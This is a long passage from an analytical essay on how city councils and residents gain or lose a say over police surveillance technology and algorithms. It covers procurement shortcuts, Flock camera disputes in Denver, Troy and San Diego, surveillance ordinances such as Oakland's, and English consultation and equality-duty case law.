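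A federal grant may leave every local step in place, since a department still has to buy the equipment and the council often has to vote to accept the money. But the grant removes the question of cost, which is the one councils are most used to asking. A member who votes no seems to be turning down free equipment that another city will take.

Automatic renewal needs no new approval, because the contract continues unless someone cancels it. This protects services the city depends on, such as payroll software, if a clerk forgets a renewal date. But it also means that if a council can't agree on whether to renew the contract for a disputed system, the city may be committed for another year, whereas the same disagreement over a new purchase would prevent it.

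| Shortcut | What it usually skips | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | Bidding, scoring, negotiation and the council's approval | A staff review, in some cities |
| Donation | The same steps, if the rules count only money spent | A contract, if the city requires one for gifts |
| Free or cheap pilot | Bidding and the council's approval, until the city wants a larger contract | The chance to test the system and refuse it |
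| Piggyback contract | Bidding and scoring, and often negotiation | A council vote |
| Federal grant | The usual argument over cost | Bidding, and often a vote to accept the money |
| Automatic renewal | Every step | The right to cancel, if someone gives notice in time |

### Is buying equipment a policy decision?

Catherine Crump, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016) that local governments make surveillance policy when they buy surveillance equipment, often without treating the decision as policy. Elected officials either approve the equipment as a purchase, frequently one covered by a federal grant, or never review it. The purchase settles questions that a council would debate at length if someone proposed them as a law. For example, a city that buys license plate readers has decided to record the movements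 of drivers who aren't suspected of anything, even if its council discussed only the price.

The argument is persuasive for systems that give officials a new power, but less so for replacements and upgrades, since a police department that replaces old radios with new ones hasn't changed its policy. Software makes this distinction hard to make, because a vendor can add a new power to a product the city already owns. A council could also buy a system first and write the rules afterwards. Crump's point would then be about timing, because once the equipment is running, the department has a practice to defend and the vendor's default settings may have become the rules.

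Surveillance ordinances require a council vote based on what a system does instead of what it costs. This is more practical than treating every purchase as policy, which would force a council to debate thousands of small contracts. Denver had no such ordinance when its dispute began.

### Denver: one camera network, three contracts

Denver installed 111 Flock license plate cameras at 70 intersections in 2024 under an eight-month pilot, according to Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers*. The following year, Mayor Mike Johnston's administration asked the city council, which must approve any contract over $500,000, to extend the contract for two years and add $666,000 to it. By then, residents and council members feared that federal immigration authorities would obtain the data, directly or through other police departments.

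The council rejected the extension 12–0 on 5 May 2025. Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* reports that the mayor's administration had withdrawn its support and asked members to vote no. A spokesperson said that the environment had changed since the pilot began and that the community had new concerns. The mayor's office also announced that it would extend the pilot, create a task force and gather public feedback.

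The vote therefore settled less than the count suggests. Members rejected a two-year deal that nobody still defended, but they did not order the police to switch the cameras off. The cameras kept running, though it would be a stretch to read the vote as permission for that. Over the summer Johnston's office signed a new contract with Flock for just under $500,000, which extended their use through October without another vote. Denver Surveillance Task Force Members and Community Organizations later complained in a letter to the council that the promised task force did not meet until 22 August, more than three months after the vote.

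On Wednesday 22 October 2025 the mayor's office announced a third arrangement, a five-month extension. The extension was free, so once again the price was too low to require a council vote. Until then, more than 80 law enforcement agencies and four FBI agents in Colorado had been able to search Denver's data, according to Denver7's *Denver bans sharing of license plate reader data with the feds*. The city cut off all outside access and said it would restore access only for agencies that signed an agreement not to share data with the federal government. Under the stricter terms, Flock would owe $100,000 each time it shared the data with federal agencies, and it agreed to block searches related to immigration or reproductive health care.

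A few hours after the announcement, nearly 700 people came to a town hall to demand that the mayor switch the cameras off. Colorado Politics' *Anger grows as Denver mayor extends Flock camera contract* (2025) describes overflow rooms and people watching through the windows. One neighbourhood association board member said her group had learned of a new camera only because its location required a notice from the city. Johnston's policy director, Tim Hoffman, took questions, but the mayor's office had already agreed to the contract.

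Councilwoman Sarah Parady, the cameras' most vocal opponent on the council, accused Mayor Johnston of negotiating in secret without consulting his own task force. Councilwoman Flor Alvidrez said, "I'm tired of seeing major public safety decisions made behind council's back." Johnston answered that "a task force is designed to give feedback" and that nobody had promised it executive power. His spokesperson said the city had spent months listening to residents and the council, which led to the changes in the contract. The spokesperson also said the extension was a trial for both Flock and the city, and that Denver would look at other vendors if it went badly. Some critics asked whether a city could ethically accept free services from a company that hoped to win a larger contract. The mayor's office said it had reviewed the deal and had no concerns about whether it met the city charter's standards.

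Johnston could also point to results. The city credited the cameras with 352 arrests and 250 recovered stolen vehicles by that October. Councilman Kevin Flynn, who supported the extension, said the system had proved its worth. The figures count cases in which the cameras contributed, and some of those arrests and recoveries would have happened anyway, but they are still a real reason for a mayor to keep the network running while the council and a task force deliberate.

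Under the six tests, the October extension has a better claim to authorisation than a police chief's purchase would have, because Johnston answers to voters and approved the cameras openly. But the claim is weaker because the charter had already sent the question to the council once, and the mayor then used two contracts that fell below the threshold for council approval. The extension clearly fails the fair hearing test, because neither the residents at the town hall nor the task force had a chance to change the decision. The new terms did respond to objections, but Parady replied that the city could have had those restrictions all along.

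In February 2026 the city auditor, Tim O'Brien, refused to countersign the Flock contract, citing a risk of liability for the city. Days later, on 24 February, Mayor Johnston announced that Denver would leave Flock for Axon, saying he had "heard the community loud and clear" (Axios, *Denver cuts ties with Flock*, 2026). He also told reporters that he respected the position of people who wanted no cameras at all, but that he had to protect residents from crime as well as protect their civil liberties (Colorado Politics, *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock*). The police chief, Ron Thomas, said the cameras had helped bring car theft down to levels not seen in years.

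The one-year Axon contract cost $150,000, less than a third of the amount that requires a vote, but the mayor's office still sent it to the council. It covered 50 cameras, fewer than half as many as Flock had operated. Axon would keep data for 21 days instead of 30 and has no national search network. Flynn said the city could cancel at any time.

The timetable left little room for outside review. According to the task force members' letter, the council received the contract on 13 March, five days before its committee voted on it, and the task force received it on 19 March, the day after the vote. The signers asked the council to wait until the task force had finished drafting regulations. But the existing Flock contract expired on 31 March, so waiting would have left Denver without plate readers. Supporters could reasonably call that a drawback, but the administration had helped create it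 by setting the end date and bringing the replacement forward only weeks before.

On 31 March 2026 the council approved the contract 7–6, as The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026) reports. The main disagreement was over whether to pass an ordinance first. Parady wanted one because under the contract alone the police and the mayor would decide whether to add cameras. She said the council had already made that mistake when it let Flock expand without oversight. Flynn thought the contract had "stronger safeguards and recourse than an ordinance will have", since an ordinance sets only general policy. Hoffman promised the city would not expand the contract or add cameras during the year. Flynn is probably right that a detailed contract can bind a vendor more tightly than a general law, but his argument doesn't address Parady's concern about who controls the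 city's side of the contract.

The cameras ran throughout the almost eleven months between the 12–0 vote and the 7–6 vote. The objectors still ended up with fewer cameras, shorter storage periods and a vendor with no national network, changes that public pressure produced while the council had no formal say. But because of the delay, the council eventually voted on a replacement for a network that police had used for nearly two years, not on whether to start one.

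### Troy: a contract that renewed itself

Troy, a city of about 50,000 people near Albany, New York, had used Flock cameras for more than five years. By 2026 it had 26 of them, which cost $78,000 a year. The deputy police chief said nobody had submitted a complaint about them before that year. Most members of the council, all of them Democrats, took office in 2026. The mayor, Carmella Mantello, is a Republican.

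Troy's contract with Flock for cameras was due to end on 31 March. It would renew automatically for at least a year unless the city or Flock gave notice 30 days before the end, so the city had until about 1 March. Samantha Simmons (2026), in *City of Troy officials and residents engaged in heated debate*, reports that council members said they did not receive the proposed extension until after that deadline. When they took it up on 19 March, so many people came that the city opened an overflow room. Simmons reported that more than 100 people spoke against the cameras, though her station, WAMC, later described more than two dozen speakers.

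Mantello and the police presented their case for over an hour. The police chief, Dan DeWolf, said the cameras had helped officers support a person in crisis that week and had helped after a stabbing on a college campus in 2022. His deputy said the city owned the data and the system deleted it after 30 days. Mantello called the campaign against the cameras an effort to defund the police, regardless of what its supporters called it. Councilwoman Noreen McKee was worried about privacy but said that if someone stole her car, she would want the police to check the cameras.

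After six hours, the council postponed its decision on the extension. The existing contract then renewed automatically, although a postponement would ordinarily have left the city without a new contract. Voting against the extension that night might not have prevented the renewal either, because the deadline for giving notice had already passed. However, the city had said that Flock was "on standby" while the council considered the matter.

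On 1 April the council president, Sue Steele, said the council would direct the city auditor not to pay Flock. The council argued that the renewal was invalid because its members had not had enough notice. That evening Mayor Mantello declared a public safety emergency to keep the cameras running. Shrestha (2026), in *Troy mayor declares public safety emergency amid Flock camera debate*, reports that Mantello thought the city could lose the cameras and still owe Flock the money if it refused to pay, and that the council was overstepping its powers by withholding funds from a properly signed contract. The city charter allows the mayor, in an emergency, to employ people needed for protective measures. Steele replied that there was no emergency.

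Mantello's concern about liability was serious. A city that ignores a valid contract may have to pay legal fees as well as the vendor's bill. But the council disputed the contract's validity, and the declaration let the mayor settle that question alone, at least temporarily. The danger Mantello described also came from the council's use of its control over spending. If a council's refusal to pay for something can count as an emergency, the council controls spending only as long as the mayor agrees with it.

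The council sued on 11 May in the state trial court for Rensselaer County under Article 78, New York's procedure for challenging the acts of public officials. According to WGNA (2026), a local radio station, the suit accuses Mantello of abusing the emergency power and improperly authorising the $78,000 payment. It asks the court to declare the mayor's actions unlawful, which would void the renewal. Mantello called the suit frivolous.

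The two sides did agree on some rules that month. Police1's *N.Y. mayor's emergency order to keep ALPR program active leads to policy changes* lists annual audits for the mayor and council, a ban on federal access, and wider prohibitions on using the cameras for immigration enforcement or to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. The police could share data only with in-state agencies, and only case by case. The city also began a 60-day review, which Mantello hoped would show council members how useful the cameras were.

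WAMC's *Troy takes steps toward Flock camera compromise* (2026) reports that this did not end the dispute. The council still wanted a local law, and its draft required footage to be deleted within 48 hours. Mantello objected, with good practical reason, that many victims take longer than that to report a crime. Steele said the lawsuit was a separate issue because it concerned the emergency declaration and the mayor's signing without the council's authority. The new rules could make the cameras less intrusive without settling who had the right to renew them.

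The council then changed the emergency power. It voted 7–0 for a law that replaced a single paragraph on emergencies with three and a half pages and allowed the council to overturn a mayor's declaration. The law applied to declarations already in effect. In WAMC's *Troy City Council limits mayor's emergency powers after Flock dispute*, the law's sponsor, Shikole Struber, says that she based it on existing state law and added only a duty to publish emergency orders on the city's website and email system. Mantello said she had inherited the power and called the law a political move. She vetoed it, and the council overrode the veto on 17 September. The lawsuit was still undecided when the council passed the law.

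WAMC's *Troy council overrides mayor's license plate camera law veto* (2026) reports that in October the council overrode a second veto, this time of a law restricting plate readers. Seven months after a $78,000 contract renewed automatically, the council had set rules for the cameras by its own vote. It could do so because it was united, since an override takes five of the seven members. A council that opposed the mayor by 4–3 could have passed both laws and lost both to vetoes. Automatic renewal had raised the number of votes needed to decide the question from a bare majority to a large one, as the veto rule did in Los Angeles.

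### San Francisco raises its threshold

Voters can also reduce the number of contracts that need a vote by elected officials. In November 2026 San Franciscans passed Proposition E, which raised the value at which a contract needs approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, from $10 million to $25 million. It also gave the city administrator, whom the mayor appoints, sole charge of buying goods, services and technology, and extended the administrator's term from five years to ten. KQED's *San Francisco, Proposition E* (2026) gives the yes vote as 63.7% in the count of 10 November.

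Supporters, including Mayor Daniel Lurie and board president Rafael Mandelman, said the existing system had too many layers and wasted time. Opponents said the measure would concentrate power in an appointed official and let more contracts avoid public input and board review. Both claims can be true. A city that takes a year to buy software may get worse software, which also harms its residents. But the hearings that slow a purchase are often residents' only chance to object to it.

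The new threshold has a stronger democratic basis than most, because a majority of voters approved it directly. But they approved a general purchasing rule, not any particular system. Although a supervisor asked why nobody voted on a $20 million system can fairly answer that the voters wanted it that way, that answer alone doesn't meet the test of authorisation. Voters may reasonably give up the safeguard of a separate vote for office software, but they could not have weighed the effects of a scoring tool that no vendor had yet offered.

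The change makes little difference for plate readers. At Troy's price, $10 million would pay for the cameras for 128 years and $25 million for 320, so such a contract would never reach either threshold. San Francisco has a surveillance ordinance for such systems. The measure matters more for large purchases that don't count as surveillance, such as a new platform for benefits or case records, which may include automated scoring. The administrator's longer term also matters for these purchases. San Francisco's mayors can serve only eight years in a row, so a mayor who wins office by promising to change what the city buys may have to work with a predecessor's appointee.

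## Do surveillance ordinances give residents a real say?

American surveillance ordinances require a vote whatever a system costs, and many follow a model bill called Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has promoted since 2016. Under the bill's 2021 version (ACLU, 2021), a department needs the council's approval before it seeks a grant for surveillance technology, accepts the technology as a gift or borrows it. Those terms would have covered Palantir's gift to New Orleans and most of the other ways to avoid a vote that depend on a low price. New York University law professor Vincent Southerland, in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, counts more than 20 jurisdictions with laws of this kind.

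More council votes give residents more influence only if councils sometimes change or reject police proposals. Oakland, California, is a good place to check because its ordinance is among the strictest.

### Police drones in Oakland

Oakland's law grew out of a dispute over a planned surveillance centre at the city's port. In 2014 the council required an advisory body to write a privacy policy before the centre opened. A permanent Privacy Advisory Commission followed, and its members drafted a general ordinance with city staff. The draft text is in *Surveillance Ordinance* (DeVries, 2017), the staff report that recommended the law. The council passed an amended version in 2018. *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment* (Fidler, 2020), a study of 14 local laws, describes Oakland's as a gold standard.

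The police department's drones went through the whole process. A drone with a camera clearly falls under the draft's definition of surveillance technology, which covers any electronic device or system used or designed to collect, analyse or share information that someone could link to a person or group, including images, sound, location, body heat and smell. The draft excludes office equipment, parking-ticket devices, hand-held cameras, radios and email. It also excludes city databases, unless they hold data that surveillance technology gathered.

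This definition is hard to draft because, as the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing* explains, it must be broad enough to cover future technology and narrow enough for officials to apply. Seattle's first ordinance, from 2013, focused on hardware. In 2016 it came out that the city's police had bought Geofeedia, software for monitoring social media, without giving officials the notice the law required. Seattle rewrote its ordinance the next year.

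In Oakland, a department must notify the commission before seeking money or inviting proposals. The commission has nine unpaid members, whom the mayor appoints and the council confirms. Six must live in the city, and none may hold elected office. The commission can object at this stage, but under the draft the department can continue anyway.

The department must then write an impact report and a use policy. The draft lists eleven subjects for the impact report, including where the equipment will go and the crime figures there, possible harm to particular communities, the full cost, and the experience of other governments. The department must also describe the alternatives it considered and explain why each is inadequate. The use policy sets out who may use the equipment and for what, how long the city keeps the data, who outside the city may see it, and how someone will check that officers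 follow the rules.

According to DeGroff and Cahn's *New CCOPS on the Beat* (2021), commissioners in February 2020 questioned a report on earlier emergency drone flights because they thought the police had broken the ordinance. They sent the impact report and draft policy to a special committee because they worried about flights over large crowds. In June the commission approved the policy on the condition that the city use grant money and buy only a drone whose capabilities matched the policy. The limit on capabilities is more reliable than a written prohibition, because officers can't misuse a feature the drone doesn't have.

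If the commission takes no position within 90 days, the draft lets the department go to the council anyway. The public must receive the impact report, the policy and the commission's recommendation at least 15 days before a hearing. Before approving a system, the council has to find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that the proposal will protect civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The last finding is demanding as written, but the draft leaves it to the council's judgement, so a member who trusts the police chief could vote for it on thin evidence. Oakland's council approved the drones in December 2020 and kept both of the commission's conditions.

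After approval, an annual report covers how the department used the system, which outside agencies received data, what residents complained about, whether anyone broke the policy, and whether the system worked. The commission reviews the report, and the council decides again whether the benefits outweigh the costs. If they don't, the draft requires the council to end the system's use or change the policy. This comes close to writing the test of revocability into law.

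Residents can also sue. The draft let any person ask a court to enforce the ordinance, and let anyone the city had unlawfully watched claim at least $1,000. DeVries warned that the wording was broad enough to penalise an employee for filing a report late. The draft also made deliberate violations a crime, but the council replaced that clause with workplace discipline.

This process takes time, and DeVries could not estimate how much staff work the law would create. But it can improve a system that nobody wants to ban. Before the ordinance passed, the commission followed a similar process with the city's parking department and the vendor of a "smart parking" system, and the resulting policies better protected drivers' personal information.

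### What Oakland's commission could and couldn't stop

The commission has influenced more than the wording of policies. In March 2020 its members objected to a proposal to spend $75,000 on cameras on private property in Chinatown, whose footage the police would have shared. After the commission signalled that it would not recommend the grant, the sponsors withdrew the plan, and the money went to street lighting. While reviewing a crime analysis tool, commissioners found that it had a predictive policing function. The council then adopted their proposed ban on predictive policing and on biometric surveillance, which identifies people by physical features such as their faces.

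According to Fidler, Oakland's police used their cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate phones, three times in 2017, always in homicide investigations. Baltimore's log for 2014 ran to more than 30 pages, and only about 14% of the uses concerned homicides. Fidler treats the comparison as a hopeful anecdote, since the cities differ in many ways. Oakland's ordinance can't explain the city's low use of the device, because the council had not yet passed it. But the police were already following a use policy that they had written with the commission, so the example does support writing such policies together.

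The dispute over license plate readers showed the limits of the commission's power. The commission began reviewing the police department's existing readers in 2019. In February 2021 it recommended that the council ban them for two years, largely because the police had not carried out regular audits, documented requests for data or presented annual reports. The department kept the data for two years, although the commission found that most searches took place within 48 hours of collection. Brian Hofer, one of the commissioners, sued the city that year, accusing it of breaking the ordinance, and the police kept using the readers while the case was pending.

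Hofer blamed a police culture that had not changed, and said that without the underlying data, volunteers could not verify what the police told them. Oakland's process gives residents more notice and a better hearing than a routine purchase does. But suing to get a missing report is slow, and the council can ignore the commission's recommendations.

### Disclosure without a vote

New York City's law, passed in June 2020, requires the police to publish use policies and annual reports but gives the council no power to approve or refuse a system. Fidler attributes this to the structure of the city's government, which limits the council to this kind of oversight. The police posted draft policies and took comments until 25 February 2021. As of early February, the city had scheduled no public meetings on them.

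The council had no vote when the police department acquired Digidog, a 70-pound robot dog with cameras and lights, in August 2020. Officers used it about half a dozen times, including at a public housing building. A video of it then spread on social media, and the outcry led the department to give it up in April 2021. Protest can therefore work where the council has no vote, but this protest began because a passer-by saw the machine, not because the department had published a policy. Residents also had no date on which an elected body had to answer them.

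Other ordinances require a vote but make exceptions for the police. In 2021, Tyler Takemoto and Ari Chivukula, law students at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the local laws for the university's Samuelson Clinic and found six jurisdictions, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Palo Alto, California, that exempt officers when they carry out a warrant or respond to a crisis. Most cities also gave the police broad freedom in emergencies. Such exceptions are reasonable because some emergencies, such as a kidnapping, can't wait for a council hearing. But officers may define "emergency" too broadly, so EFF, the digital rights group, recommends writing the exemption narrowly.

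Police who are exempt in particular circumstances are still subject to the law in others. Cambridge's second annual report, published in February 2020, covered more than 40 technologies in 23 city departments, and the police accounted for 26 of them. That October a council committee asked for much more detail about ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, including how often residents reported shots that the system had missed.

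The right to sue varies even more. Four of the 14 laws in Fidler's study give residents a broad right to sue. Five allow lawsuits only under limited conditions, usually after the city has had notice of the violation and time to correct it. Five give no right to sue, and Palo Alto's expressly rules it out.

| Place | Must the council approve new systems? | Can residents sue over violations? |
|---|---|---|
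| Oakland | Yes | Yes, broadly |
| Santa Clara County | Yes | Yes, after giving notice |
| Palo Alto | Yes | No |
| New York City | No | No |

Contracts can also keep residents from learning how a system works. Vendors often insist on non-disclosure agreements, and Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws*, found that only Oakland, Lawrence (Massachusetts) and Yellow Springs (Ohio) banned them. An impact report is of little use to residents if a non-disclosure agreement requires the city to leave out important facts.

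### How often do councils refuse?

Fidler's study is the broadest evaluation. It compares the laws of thirteen cities and one county as of August 2020, and traces the debates behind them where council records were searchable. Seven places were actively overseeing surveillance and four were not. Two laws were too new to judge, and public documents were inconclusive for Nashville. The inactive places were mostly small and may not have bought any surveillance technology. The study counted cities as active even if they had only received reports, so its results show whether officials used the procedure but don't show whether residents changed any decisions.

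Even active cities were slow to carry out reviews. Berkeley passed its law in 2018, but two years later its council had properly reviewed only one policy, for body cameras. When the city manager tried to acquire a system that photographs streets without going through the ordinance, the mayor and several councillors forced the purchase back into the process. Even when officials need reminding to follow an ordinance, councillors can use it to insist on a review.

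DeGroff and Cahn's report for the law firm Hogan Lovells and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, covers 15 laws, including one for the Bay Area's rail system. All but New York's required approval before a purchase. DeGroff and Cahn found signs that the laws were making surveillance more visible. They also found vague or boilerplate reports, and documents that were hard for the public to find. They noted that the laws depend on local groups with the time to read what the police publish.

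Southerland looked for cases where Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco had refused a surveillance technology. All four cities had some form of advisory body. He used public records, press reports and interviews, including two with members of Seattle's advisory group. By September 2021 Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none. Berkeley's police review commission had approved all four systems that came before it. In San Francisco, nearly two years after the law passed, only two of 44 police technologies had an approved policy, and the police could keep using the others in the meantime. In 2024 San Francisco voters loosened the rules for the police.

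These refusal counts understate what the laws do. Most of the reviews concerned equipment that the police already had, which is harder to refuse than something new. The counts also miss proposals that departments abandon, like the Chinatown cameras, or never make. Amendments are a better measure, and the results are mixed. Seattle's advisory group wanted the police to use plate reader data only for criminal investigations and to keep it for 45 days instead of 90. The final policy included the first restriction but kept the 90-day retention period.

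Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington, who served on the Seattle group, told Southerland that the council often rejected the group's advice and did not have to say why. The group also had a heavy workload, and three of its seven seats were empty. The policy file for the police department's patrol-car plate readers ran to 353 pages. An advisory board like this can still inform the public, but it is a weak form of fair hearing. Requiring the council to answer each recommendation in writing would improve it with little extra work and leave the decision with elected members.

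### Do the laws entrench surveillance?

Some opponents of police surveillance think these ordinances make things worse. Vice's *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed* argues that they draw effort away from real change and help entrench what their supporters oppose. Once a council has reviewed and approved a system, the police can answer any later complaint by pointing to the process. Southerland accepts much of this. In the four cities he studied, the police kept using most of the technologies they already had, now with official approval.

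Southerland nevertheless thinks that opponents should use the laws. Seattle's inventory revealed that the transportation department had been tracking cars and people through their wireless signals, which even a member of the city's advisory group had not known. All four cities banned at least one technology. In Seattle, a resident's records request showed that a detective had used facial recognition without permission. Because this violated an ordinance, the disclosure caused a controversy that helped bring about a countywide ban. The published version of Southerland's article, *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023), proposes amending the laws and shifting power to the communities that police watch most. Advocates could then use the amended laws as one tool among several.

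Southerland's goal is to end police surveillance, which is different from giving residents a say. Residents who want more surveillance are also entitled to a say, and in Seattle some asked for extra cameras to keep cars out of bike lanes and make parks safer. If a council never refused a system, its ordinance would be suspect, but refusing every system would be no more democratic. The objection about entrenchment is strongest when approval is practically permanent. If a council must review a system every year, the record that protects the police from complaints can also be used against them.

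### San Diego's two camera networks

San Diego has shut down two networks of streetlight cameras, one before it had a surveillance ordinance and one after. About 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. Its Sustainability Department had proposed them to collect data on traffic and parking. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), reproduces a San Diego Union-Tribune history of the dispute. PANA works with immigrants and refugees and campaigned against the cameras.

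The police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 of the streetlights had cameras. In 2018 officers began using the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a fast-food restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy shooting a fleeing man, and prosecutors later used the images to convict the deputy. The footage was useful to the public, but the city had presented the project as a source of traffic data, and residents had never had a chance to debate its use by police.

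Privacy and civil rights groups joined technology experts in opposing it. In January 2020 a council committee rejected a proposed policy for the streetlights and asked for a law instead. The cameras were off by late that summer.

The council passed its law, the TRUST ordinance, in 2022. It created a Privacy Advisory Board and put the police department's surveillance technologies before the council. In 2023 the police proposed a new network of 500 streetlight cameras with Flock plate readers, and the council approved it against the board's advice. This time the city had at least debated the network as a police system before installing it, so the decision had the authorisation that the first network lacked.

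The technology went live in 2024 and came up for review in December 2025. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* reports that the police credited the plate readers with helping in more than 600 investigations, which led to more than 420 arrests and the recovery of 440 stolen vehicles and at least 20 guns. They also said vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024. As in Denver, the case numbers are a serious argument for the system, even though detectives would have solved some of the cases anyway. The drop in thefts is weaker evidence, because the cameras were new and car theft was falling across the country that year.

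Opponents pointed out that a wrong setting in the early months had let other California police agencies search San Diego's data. The police chief, Scott Wahl, called it "an honest miss" that the department had quickly fixed. Mayor Todd Gloria said that the city now audited the system weekly, deleted data after 30 days and shared none with immigration agencies. Several neighbouring police forces kept their data for a year. Councilman Raul Campillo argued that San Diego had one of the strongest use policies for the technology and that giving up the technology would be short-sighted.

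The Privacy Advisory Board had recommended in November that the city stop using Flock. A week later, the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice. Hundreds of people spoke at the full council's meeting, most of them against the plate readers. After nearly six hours, members unanimously approved 52 of the police department's 54 use policies. They approved the policy on streetlight cameras 6–2 and the one on plate readers 5–3.

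### Why the council changed its mind

In October 2026 Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the plate readers the year before, said he wanted to end the Flock contract. McWhinney (2026) reported the switch on 13 October in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*. Eight days later a council committee also voted to end the contract, but the full council still had to agree and the mayor could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*).

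Then news broke that the police had used plate readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department replied that its internal affairs unit had used the system in six investigations of alleged employee misconduct, and that its policy allowed this. Campillo and another member, Marni von Wilpert, withdrew their support. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that, with Whitburn, they gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. The mayor then said he wouldn't use his veto.

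Council president Joe LaCava moved the annual review forward from December because of the news. On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the police department's authority to use Flock. It also voted 5–2 to end the streetlight camera programme, and kept dozens of other technologies. The city then passed the test of revocability more cleanly than most cities could. By noon the next day officers had lost access, except for two administrators who were closing the system down. The city arranged to delete the data that the police had not already saved as evidence, and the supplier agreed to remove the cameras free of charge.

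The ordinance does not explain why the votes changed, since it also applied when the council approved the readers in 2025. Members had already rejected the board's advice twice. The politics around the cameras had changed. The Union-Tribune's history links the larger opposition to the federal immigration crackdown and a national campaign against Flock, and KPBS counted 20 places that had rejected or stopped using the company's technology in 2025. Denver, which had no ordinance, also dropped Flock in 2026, and San Diego residents had forced the city's first network to shut down without one. Campillo's stated reason for switching was a local event, the police tracking case.

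The ordinance did create a decision that this pressure could influence. In Troy the contract renewed automatically before the council voted, and in Denver the mayor kept the cameras running with contracts too small to need approval. San Diego's council had a scheduled review at which it could withdraw permission regardless of the contract's cost, and LaCava only had to bring it forward. The earlier vote also mattered because it had put every member's position on record, so residents who wanted to change the result knew whom to persuade.

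Supporters of the cameras can fairly object that the council ended a useful system when a narrower remedy was available. Campillo had asked for a suspension and an audit, and the annual review allowed council members to change the terms instead of withdrawing permission. They could have barred plate readers from personnel investigations and kept them for stolen cars. But the people who had said in 2025 that the safeguards were sufficient now had to explain why those safeguards had allowed a victim to be tracked, and the department answered that it had followed the policy.

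The review also favored the system's defenders because the mayor could veto a decision to end the contract. Opponents needed six of the nine votes to be sure of winning, while five had been enough to keep the readers the year before. If permission expired each year unless the council renewed it, supporters would have to win a majority. That requirement would be too burdensome for routine equipment such as vehicle trackers, but reasonable for a network that records every driver in the city.

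## What say do residents get over algorithms in welfare and other services?

San Diego's surveillance ordinance required a yearly review at which the council could end the city's camera network. Such laws rarely cover risk scores or chatbots. Oakland's draft, for example, had an exception for city databases, so it would not have covered a fraud score that staff calculate from benefit applications.

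Residents who want a say over those systems depend on broader rules about consultation, equality, impact assessment and disclosure. The best-developed of these rules are in England and the European Union. They usually require officials to consult people, assess likely effects or publish information, but leave the decision to the officials.

### What counts as consultation in England

English councils have no general duty to consult people before adopting a measure that affects them, as Lord Reed explained in the UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). The duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or established practice, or an interest strong enough to create a legitimate expectation. If none of these applies, a council could start scoring benefit claims with an algorithm without consulting anyone. The Court of Appeal held in an earlier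 case, Coughlan, that any consultation must be fair, even if the council had no duty to hold one.

The courts judge fairness by four requirements called the Gunning principles. They come from a 1985 case in which a judge quashed the London borough of Brent's decision to close two schools.

A council must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. The courts let it present a preferred option as long as people can tell what the other options are. If a department has already signed a contract for a risk model or built the expected savings into its budget, it is probably too late to consult.

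The council must also give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently. Haringey, another London borough, lost its case on this point. In 2013 the national government abolished a benefit that covered council tax, the local property tax, for poorer households, and told each council to design a replacement with about 10% less money. Haringey proposed to cut support for working-age claimants by about a fifth, and delivered consultation papers to the 36,000 households that received it. The papers presented the cut as the consequence of the lost funding. They did not mention that the council could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its £76.8 million of reserves. Yet 58% of English councils found other ways to absorb at least part of the loss.

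All five judges found Haringey's consultation unlawful, though the council did not have to discuss the alternatives at length. Lord Wilson thought Birmingham's consultation document on a similar cut was fair because it named the other options in a few lines and explained the difficulty with them. By the same reasoning, a council that asks which data its fraud model should use would mislead people if it left out the option of paying for more caseworkers instead of using a model.

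People need adequate time to consider the proposal and reply. Haringey allowed almost twelve weeks, and timing did not decide the case. A plan to score benefit claims may need longer than a tax proposal because claimants have to work out how the score would affect them before they can comment usefully. Lord Wilson noted that poorer residents may need more specific information than a public body would, and that fairness demands somewhat more when a council plans to take away an existing benefit.

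Finally, the council must conscientiously take the responses into account, though it need not follow the majority. Haringey received 1,251 completed questionnaires, which split 43% to 44% on whether to spread the cut equally. It then exempted disabled people, partly because of what respondents said. So the consultation changed the scheme, but only within limits the council had already set.

The claimant won little in practice. The court declared the consultation unlawful but refused to order a new one, because the scheme had been running for well over a year and Haringey did not plan to revise it. The case concerned tax relief, not software, so it applies to algorithms only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

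### The duty to look for bias

Britain's public sector equality duty, set out in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires every public authority to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality whenever it exercises its functions. Parliament strengthened an older duty on local councils after the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police.

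The leading case on algorithms is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The force offered several defences for this, and the court rejected them all.

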